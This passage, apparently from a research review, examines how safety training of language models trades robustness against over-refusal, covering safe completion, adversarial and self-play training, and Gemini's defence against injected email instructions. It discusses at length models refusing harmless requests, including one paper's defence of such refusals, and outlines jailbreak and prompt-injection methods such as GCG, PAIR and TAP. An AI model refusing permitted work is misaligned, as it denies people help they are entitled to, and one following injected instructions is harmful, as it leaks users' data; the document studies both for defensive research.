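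Compliance stayed level only for Llama. It fell by 9 to 15 points for the other models even without refusal statements, so developers who use rationales still have to limit the number of safety examples or balance them with harmless ones.

Removing the refusal statement had no consistent effect on general ability. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% with full refusals to 69% with rationales alone, while Gemma-2-9B rose from 59% to 65%. Removing the statement also has a drawback that the tests don't measure, because a reply that only explains why an act is dangerous doesn't plainly say that the model won't help.

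### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in August 2025, no longer treats refusal as the goal. They show why this is useful with two prompts that asked the o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model, which had been through refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its decision depended on the user's apparent intent, even though the information requested was equally dangerous.

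Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt and the written safety policy, then responds with a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Developers discard examples with unsafe answers, remove the policy from the remaining prompts, and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety (h · s).

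With invented scores for a question that has both legitimate and harmful uses, the reward works like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

General guidance wins because it is the most helpful reply that stays within the policy. If the question were harmless and the full answer had a safety score of 1, the full answer would win.

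Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse and another to use safe completion, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. According to automatic graders, the safe-completion model gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear, and the two models were about equally safe when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

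People then compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

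These results are weaker evidence about over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the controlled test, helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless ones. A flat refusal scored 1 and a reply that taught the user about safety scored 2, so much of the gain came from better refusals of requests that the model was right to decline.

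The method can also replace refusals with vague answers, which a test that searches for refusal phrases would count as compliance. This can happen when the safety grader mistakenly scores a full answer to a harmless question at 0.2, because general guidance then again earns the higher reward. On malicious requests about illegal acts, the safe-completion model was also slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

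Safe completion may also be less common in models that take images as well as text. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of such models, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, but it averaged only 7.9%. GPT-5-Nano had the best single result, 12.9%, but its behaviour was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly.

### Attackers who adapt to the remedy

The tests of these remedies used fixed collections of prompts, whereas an adaptive attacker tries many prompts on the finished model and revises them until one works. Bianchi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks and expected experts to find ways around their models' safeguards. Kim and Kim's test sets included jailbreaks, but none designed against the new models. OpenAI's tests included prompts from real ChatGPT users, some of them malicious, but Yuan and colleagues report no search for prompts that would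 defeat safe completion.

Fixed tests could miss weaknesses that the remedies create. Contrastive refinement separates prompts by their activations, so an attacker could search for a harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmless one. Safe completion scores each reply separately, so an attacker could ask for several pieces of general guidance and combine them. It is unclear whether either attack would work.

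*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the necessary test. It evaluates a method called Answer-Then-Check on jailbreaks, over-refusal and safe completion together. The jailbreaks include prompts from PAIR and GCG, two automated methods that search for successful attacks. But the researchers generated one set of prompts by running PAIR against GPT-4o-mini, then reused them on other models. Reused prompts test whether attacks transfer between models, and they are easier to defend against than an attacker who can keep searching.

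## What happens when language models are trained on attacks found by search or in rounds?

To prepare a model for attackers who keep searching for weaknesses, developers can search for attacks during training. They either use an algorithm to optimise attacks against the current model or have an attacker model write prompts in rounds, and then train on the results. These methods have made language models much harder to attack, but most of the models tested for over-refusal also refused many more harmless requests.

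### Suffixes found by search

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which trains a model against attacks found by GCG. GCG is a search algorithm that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing them to make a harmful reply more likely. Computing one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes, which is too slow to start afresh for every batch, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, it draws eight, improves them with five steps of search against the current model, and then updates the model. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

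The loss has three terms:

$$L=-\log\left(1-\pi(t\mid x)\right)-\log\pi(r\mid x)+L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here x is the attacked prompt, t is the harmful reply the attacker wants, r is a fixed refusal, and π gives the model's probability for a reply. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

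GCG succeeded against the resulting model, R2D2, 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust model, Llama 2 13B. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, R2D2 scored 6.0 and a standard assistant from the same model family scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can preserve general performance.

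Later tests contradict them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests. It refused the command "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands. It scored 5.7 on MT-Bench, while Zephyr, an assistant built from the same pretrained model without training on attacks, scored 7.3.

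Researchers usually run MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Run that way, it did not reveal the problem, and R2D2 scored slightly higher than Zephyr. When the template was added, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and Zephyr refused none.

A shortage of harmless data does not explain these refusals. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2's code puts 224 ordinary examples and 32 attacks in each batch. But the ordinary conversations may have included few short commands. Xue and colleagues found that harmless examples help most when they resemble the harmful prompts, which is consistent with R2D2's failure.

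### Attacks collected in rounds

A second approach replaces the token-by-token search with a model that writes whole prompts. In Meta's *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an attacker model writes prompts, the defender answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The next attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender trains only on answers that score well on both measures.

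The helpfulness score is meant to prevent excessive caution. In one example, the defender curtly refused to write a tweet containing a stereotype. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the algorithm discarded it. The algorithm kept an answer about avoiding tax that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. That answer warned about the law and then listed questions to ask an accountant about legal savings.

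The defender was a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. Before the first round, it gave unsafe answers to 31.4% of a held-out set of attack prompts. That rate fell to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and then 4.8% over four rounds. These figures come from the same safety model that was used to select the training data. Human judges found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The rounds added no ordinary training data, and helpfulness on ordinary questions was 3 to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. Ge and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

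The method has no setting for attack strength. Pressure depends on how well the attacker learns, and it eventually fell without being adjusted. The attacker's own prompts drew unsafe answers 30% of the time in round one, 32% in round two, 20% in round three and 10% in round four. By then there were too few successful attacks to train on, so Ge and colleagues stopped. In the first round, they also put a safety instruction in front of the prompts because the defender produced too few safe answers. They dropped it in later rounds because it tended to make a better-trained model over-conservative.

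### Attacks on embeddings and hidden layers

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly, using gradients much as PGD does with pixels. The attacker can change each token's embedding by at most ε, which provides the perturbation budget that ordinary prompts lack. Most altered embeddings match no real word, so no user could type these attacks. Training on them is useful only if the resistance carries over to real prompts.

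They set ε to between 5% and 30% of the average embedding size, depending on the model, and ran ten attack steps. In total, training needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, CAT, uses losses like those of R2D2 and seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed the probability of the harmful reply too low. The researchers therefore capped the two safety terms, so that training past a set point barely lowers the loss.

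Their second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary data and limits the change from the original model instead:

$$L=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(r\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(t\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(t\mid x)}$$

π₀ is the original model and δ is the attack. The value h measures how much more strongly the trained model under attack prefers the refusal r to the harmful reply t than the original model did without an attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. Training then aims to multiply the odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4, and penalises the model for going further.

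On Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, CAPO did better than CAT. GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, never succeeded against the CAPO model, and it answered 90% of the 40 plainly harmless requests. PAIR still succeeded against the CAT model 40% of the time, and that model answered only 65% of the harmless requests. The original model answered 97.5% of them.

Xhonneux and colleagues also varied ε and β across seven versions of Gemma, a small Google model. The results ranged from very robust models that scored zero on MMLU to models no more robust than the original. In the main text, they report that a larger ε raises robustness and lowers MMLU scores, but in the appendix they describe the opposite. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a trade-off but little help in choosing ε.

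Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and let the attacker change the activations that pass between them:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\left(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\right)$$

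They reason that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a small change there may trigger a failure that no known input triggers. They trained classifiers at several values of ε and compared the best combinations of clean and robust performance. For images, all of these combinations came from latent training, even against 18 types of attack not used in training. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, latent training improved the combinations only slightly more than training on attacks on embeddings did. Both models were classifiers, so these experiments provide no evidence about refusals.

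### Mixing paraphrases with attacks on embeddings

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) provides that evidence for several methods at once. In the paper's own method, a language model first rewrites a harmful request more persuasively, and the algorithm then attacks the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. By default, half of the batches use rewritten prompts and half use the plain requests, and the algorithm attacks the embeddings in both. As in R2D2, a separate loss on ordinary conversations protects usefulness.

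The next table gives a worst-case rate, the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. "Paraphrases only" means training on the rewritten prompts without attacks on embeddings. The latent training is a later version of the method for language models. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

| Model | Training | Worst-case attack success | XSTest answered | MT-Bench |
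|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent | 40.0% | 63.6% | 67.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrases only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 58.6 |
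| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |

MixAT was by far the most robust method in this comparison. But Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT refused 60% of XSTest's harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its conversation quality fell by almost 18 points. The CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the plainly harmless requests but only half of the XSTest ones, so a test that uses only plainly harmless requests can miss most of the excessive refusals.

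These XSTest scores depend heavily on chance. Dékány and colleagues trained the same Zephyr model three times with different random seeds. Worst-case attack success was 12.5% each time, while the XSTest scores were 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Most published comparisons use one training run per method, so a 20-point difference between two such runs may be due to chance.

The same noise affects their test of how many attacks to include. As the share of batches with rewritten prompts rose from 10% to 100%, the XSTest score moved between 41% and 94% without a clear trend. It was highest at 100%, when the model never trained on a plain harmful request. XSTest scores were also high for most models trained only on paraphrases. One explanation, which single runs can't confirm, is that short, plain requests resemble XSTest's questions much more closely than long persuasive ones do, so training a model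 to refuse them makes it more likely to refuse XSTest's questions too.

Adaptive attacks made a clearer difference. When Dékány and colleagues instead computed all the attacks in advance on the original model, worst-case attack success rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. XSTest scores hardly changed on Zephyr but were 16 points higher with the fixed attacks on Llama-3-8B, so some of the robustness from adaptive attacks may have come from refusing more often.

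Developers can also adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, whose effect developers can scale up or down. With the adapter at half to full strength, the Zephyr model kept good robustness and lost little usefulness. Above full strength, it began to refuse too often.

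### CHASE

In June 2026, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, returned to training in rounds, with reinforcement learning for both models. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, rewrites harmful requests so that the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, will answer them. It gets no examples of known attacks and has to discover what works. For each request it writes eight versions, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker's reward is

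$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

where r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The scores s and c, between 0 and 1, measure how specific and convincing the reply is, and I measures how well it serves the original request.

Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply the two parts because an attacker could exploit a sum. Suppose one rewrite draws a full answer (1.0) but makes the request harmless (0.1), while another draws a partial answer (0.5) and keeps the harmful intent (0.5). The first has the higher average (0.55 against 0.5), but the second has the higher product (0.25 against 0.1). OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies helpfulness by safety for a similar reason.

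The defender then trains in two stages. The first uses reinforcement learning on about 800 original harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. A reply that complies scores 0. A refusal scores

$$0.55+0.45\,Q$$

where Q rises if the refusal gives reasons and points the user to safe information. Even the worst refusal therefore scores far above any compliant answer. This stage contains no harmless prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the model already handles those well, so they would add almost no training signal, and that the original parameters stay frozen while only an adapter learns. But the adapter affects every reply, including replies to harmless requests, so freezing the rest does not protect them.

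After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%. Progress stalled because the model usually gave the same kind of reply each time it saw a prompt, which left no above-average replies to reinforce.

The second stage makes the occasional refusals reliable. The algorithm samples many replies to each rewrite and keeps the best refusal, or has another model write one if none of the replies is a refusal. The defender then learns to imitate these refusals, its own refusals of the original requests, and helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The paper describes the three groups as equal in size, which would make a third of the data harmless, but also gives the ratio of harmful to harmless examples as 1:1.

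Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five types of attack that were absent from its training. A grader gave each reply a harm score, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the reply is. The average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The defence worked best against AutoDAN, reducing scores by 51% and 75% on two sets of requests. The reductions were smaller, at 20% and 28%, against PAIR, which adapts to the defender's refusals. On one of the sets, translating requests into less common languages became a slightly more effective attack after training.

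A control experiment supports training on varied attacks. An otherwise identical defender trained on PAIR prompts cut harm scores by 72% and 87% on PAIR, but by only 28.6% on average.

### The cost to users

The trained defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts. These came from Alpaca, the collection that had supplied the harmless training examples, so this was an easy test. On XSTest, the defender answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts:

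| Type of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | 40% |
| Safe targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

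Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report the model's XSTest score before training, but Dékány and colleagues measured it at 94.4%, so CHASE seems to have cut compliance by about half. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mostly because its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities got worse. MixAT did less damage to the same model, which scored 59.2% on XSTest after training and whose MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 6.2.

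The CHASE paper defends these refusals as a strength. It cites a 2023 study in which 98% of jailbreak prompts collected from real users involved some pretending. Röttger and colleagues also suggested that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings might be worthwhile if it stopped simple jailbreaks. On this view, the defender has learned which kinds of prompts attacks tend to use, and its refusals follow a pattern that developers can understand.

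The argument leaves out the base rate of attacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests involve pretending. Among 100,000 requests, 98 attacks and 4,995 harmless requests would then involve pretending, so attacks would make up less than 2% of the requests that involve pretending. These numbers are invented, but the share could be even lower on a service for writers or game designers.

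Röttger and colleagues' suggestion also concerned requests for unsafe replies, whereas the XSTest prompts are safe to answer. The paper groups four types of prompt together as fictional, but two of them, safe targets and figurative language, need not involve fiction. The defender answered about a quarter of the prompts in each of these two types, so it seems to react to alarming words as well as to stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues concede in their limitations section that it responds to the framing of requests and not to what the user intends.

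Two further rounds made the defender much harder to attack, with harm scores 66.1% below the original model's after the second round and 76.0% below after the third. The paper reports only attack results for these rounds, with no XSTest, MT-Bench or Alpaca scores. On one set of requests, the defender refused 57% of AutoDAN attacks after the first round and 86% after the third. This could mean that it had become better at recognising attacks, or that it now refused almost anything presented as a story. Ge and colleagues measured helpfulness after every round but never tested harmless lookalikes, so neither project shows how over-refusal changes over successive rounds.

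### Training Gemini to ignore injected instructions

Google trained its Gemini models against a different threat, in which the user is harmless but the material the model reads for them contains an attack (Shi, Lin and colleagues, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). For example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger. If the user asked for a summary of the email, the model should write the summary and ignore those instructions. A model that refuses everything would fail these training examples.

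Google's researchers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. Automated attackers then searched for injected text that made the model leak private data. To get good replies to these attacks, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept only replies that carried out the user's request. The replies came from the model itself, which limited how far training could shift its usual behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these replies and added reinforcement learning.

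The table shows how often new attacks, optimised against each model, extracted a passport number. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP (a model refines prompts) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
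| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but TAP still almost always worked through the calendar tool. The trained model looked much more robust against old attacks, with success on 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 falling from 92% to 18%. The two models differ in general ability, so these changes may overstate or understate the effect of the training.

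Shi and colleagues write that the training caused no noticeable loss on other tasks. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, level with other top models at the time, on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two replies. That score makes a large general loss unlikely, but it does not compare the same model with and without the training. Votes on chat replies also would not measure the kind of caution this training might cause, such as an agent ignoring a legitimate instruction in a document that the user had told it to follow.

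Also adding the warning to the prompt when the model was in use cut TAP's success rate through the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning but without the adversarial training, so most of the protection came from the warning. The warning tells the model not to reveal the user's private information, and Shi and colleagues note that this could block users who want the model to share such information with someone they trust.

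## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

Most projects in the previous section trained the defender on attacks that stayed the same for a whole round. In co-training by reinforcement learning, both models keep learning, so an attack stops earning reward soon after the defender learns to resist it. Several groups have tried this with language models since 2025, and all made the models harder to attack. The effect on harmless requests ranged from a small gain to a 29-point drop in compliance, depending on the model, the test and how harmless requests were used in training.

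### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single language model takes turns as attacker and defender under different instructions. Each game starts from a seed, a plain request from the WildJailbreak collection, and half of the seeds are harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, making harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look dangerous. The defender replies to these rewritten requests and to the remaining seeds as they are, so it also practises on plain requests. The model reasons before it writes in both roles, but only the final text reaches the other role.

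A separate classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering correctly. If both amounts are 1 point, the scores are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that doesn't refuse | 0 |
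| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the defender's score with the opposite sign, so it gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. It also earns a bonus for keeping the seed's intent, which stops it from turning every seed into the same kind of prompt.

To guard against blanket refusal, the method makes harmless prompts half of the game, whereas Markasserithodi and colleagues left them out of their defender's reinforcement learning. A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts averages 2. But a defender that can't tell them apart still does better to refuse everything, because answering everything averages 0. The scores also favour refusing a harmful prompt over giving a safe partial answer, unlike OpenAI's safe-completion reward.

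On the four models that already had safeguards, the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks fell by 33 to 46 percentage points. The models complied with XSTest's harmless questions 1 to 3 points more often, but with WildJailbreak's harmless requests 1 to 5 points less often.

Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-14B. Some versions trained on ordinary conversations alongside the game. The last column shows how often a grader preferred the model's answers to general instructions over GPT-4o's, after correcting for length.

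| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak harmless answered | XSTest answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts, with conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play only | 27.2% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0% |

Training against an attacker that learns made the model more robust than training against fixed prompts, but lowered its compliance with harmless requests built like attacks by about two points. Training with self-play alone made the model more robust still, and it did not refuse much more often. However, its answers to ordinary instructions became much worse, which a test for refusals would not have detected.

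Hidden reasoning seems to help some models keep answering harmless requests. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak after self-play, compared with 93.6% for the full method. The full method also trained on ordinary conversations, which may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's hidden layers, to the same model, its XSTest compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

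### A safe equilibrium can be useless

The safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam is that when attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, no prompt draws an unsafe reply. Suppose one did, and that the unsafe reply scores −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium would be worth at most −1 to the defender. But a defender that refuses everything scores at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching to blanket refusal, and the pair could not have been at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium.

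The proof uses blanket refusal as the defender's fallback. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proves that blanket refusal can also be the equilibrium itself. *Reflections and Fragments* had already shown this for a game in which every request is malicious. The newer theorem covers a game in which a helpful answer to a harmless request scores above zero. Blanket refusal can still be an equilibrium there because the attacker chooses the prompts. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts for which no safe reply can score above zero, the defender can't do better than refuse. Against a defender that always refuses, the attacker can't do better either, because a refusal never scores below zero.

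An ideal defender, which refuses malicious requests and answers all others well, can also be at equilibrium. The attacker again sends only malicious prompts, since any other prompt would give the defender points, and the score is again zero. The two defenders would respond very differently to a question about baking bread, but the attacker never sends one, so we can't tell from the game's score which defender training has produced.

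This result concerns the idealised game. In the implemented game, the attacker must work from the seeds it receives, half of which are harmless, and it earns a bonus for preserving their intent. Liu and colleagues describe these rules as constraints on the two players. The constraints, not the theorem, protect harmless requests, and the XSTest results suggest that they worked.

A related method has no such protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also train one model in both roles, but on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless requests. A judge gives each reply a score v from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

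$$r_{\text{defender}}=\frac{5-v}{4},\qquad r_{\text{attacker}}=\frac{v-1}{4}$$

so a defender that refuses everything earns the maximum.

Their method, Safety Self-Play, also stores the cases in which either role failed, and picks the ones to repeat by the highest value of

$$(1-\bar r)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here r̄ is the latest reward on the case, n is the number of times training has repeated it, N is the number of stored cases and c is a constant. The first term favours cases the model still gets wrong, and the second favours cases that training has rarely repeated. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time with this replay and 5.5% without it.

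The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Models with four other defences refused 30 to 36%, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so the training's effect on refusals is unclear. Their trained Llama-3-8B refused 24.6%. Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.1% for an untreated Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the training increased refusals considerably, although the two studies may have used different prompts and judges.

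### Do shared parameters weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues have a second objection to Self-RedTeam. Since one set of parameters serves both roles, every update to the defender also changes the attacker. For a prompt x, a reply y and a defender's score r, the combined update is proportional to

$$r(x,y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The first term changes how likely the model is to give the reply, and the second changes how likely it is to write the attack. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere because they are made to the same parameters, and that the model settles on attacks it can already handle. The formula shows that interference is possible but not how strong it is. The model receives different instructions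 in each role, so it could learn to behave differently in each.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the original model and trains two adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. It uses the same rewards and data as Self-RedTeam. Each adapter adds 1 to 3% to the number of parameters.

The separate attackers were clearly stronger. Against the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they succeeded on 35 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 18 for Self-RedTeam's attacker. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24 and 9. Stronger attackers did not always produce safer defenders, however:

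| Qwen2.5 model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% |
| 3B | Separate adapters | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% |
| 7B | None | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% |
| 7B | Separate adapters | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% |
| 14B | None | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% |
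| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% |
| 14B | Separate adapters | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model a great deal, but on the largest model, Self-RedTeam was safer in five of seven tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate adapters, because Self-RedTeam updates all of the model's parameters while the new method trains only adapters. A larger model may benefit more from full training than it loses through interference.

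Elsewhere, the paper lists an XSTest score of 91.5% for the 7B model with separate adapters, which would mean that the method slightly improved compliance. That figure is probably an error, because no whole number of answers out of XSTest's 250 harmless questions gives 91.5%, and the same model scored 91.5% on XSTest's harmful questions. If the table's 88.4% is correct, the method reduced compliance by about three points, as Self-RedTeam did.

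### Swapped rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use two separate models and change what the attacker is rewarded for. They argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a safe reply to a harmful request nor a useful reply to a harmless one, and the defender then learns to resist confusion instead of deception.

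The AdvGame method swaps the goals for the two kinds of request. A "deflection" here is a reply that gives safe, related information instead of what the user asked for.

| Seed | Defender's reward favours | Attacker's reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A good deflection | An answer that complies |
| Harmless | An answer that complies | A good deflection |

The attacker is rewarded only if the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. It therefore gets no reward for gibberish, much as the teacher in PAIRED gets none for an unsolvable maze. An attack that changes the meaning of the seed request always receives less reward than one that preserves it.

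The judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models make such choices more reliably than they assign scores. For a prompt x with preferred reply y₊ and rejected reply y₋, the defender's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π₀ is the original model, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from the original model. The attacker has a similar loss over pairs of attacks. To keep training stable, versions of the two models with parameters averaged over recent updates write the attacks and replies.

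The next table includes DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that real users wrote:

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | WildJailbreak harmless answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

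Qwen became much more robust, while its compliance fell by about six points on WildJailbreak and one on XSTest. Llama's compliance fell by 29 points on WildJailbreak, although Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight. This loss did not show up on XSTest, where Llama's score rose. XSTest's questions are short and contain alarming words, while WildJailbreak's harmless requests are written to resemble attacks, and Llama had learned to refuse requests written that way. It also remained vulnerable to DAN, so it had not become cautious about everything.

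AdvGame also held up better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, which searches for weaknesses in the finished model. On Qwen, AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it only to 37.2%. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which adds strings of tokens that need not be readable. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in readable language.

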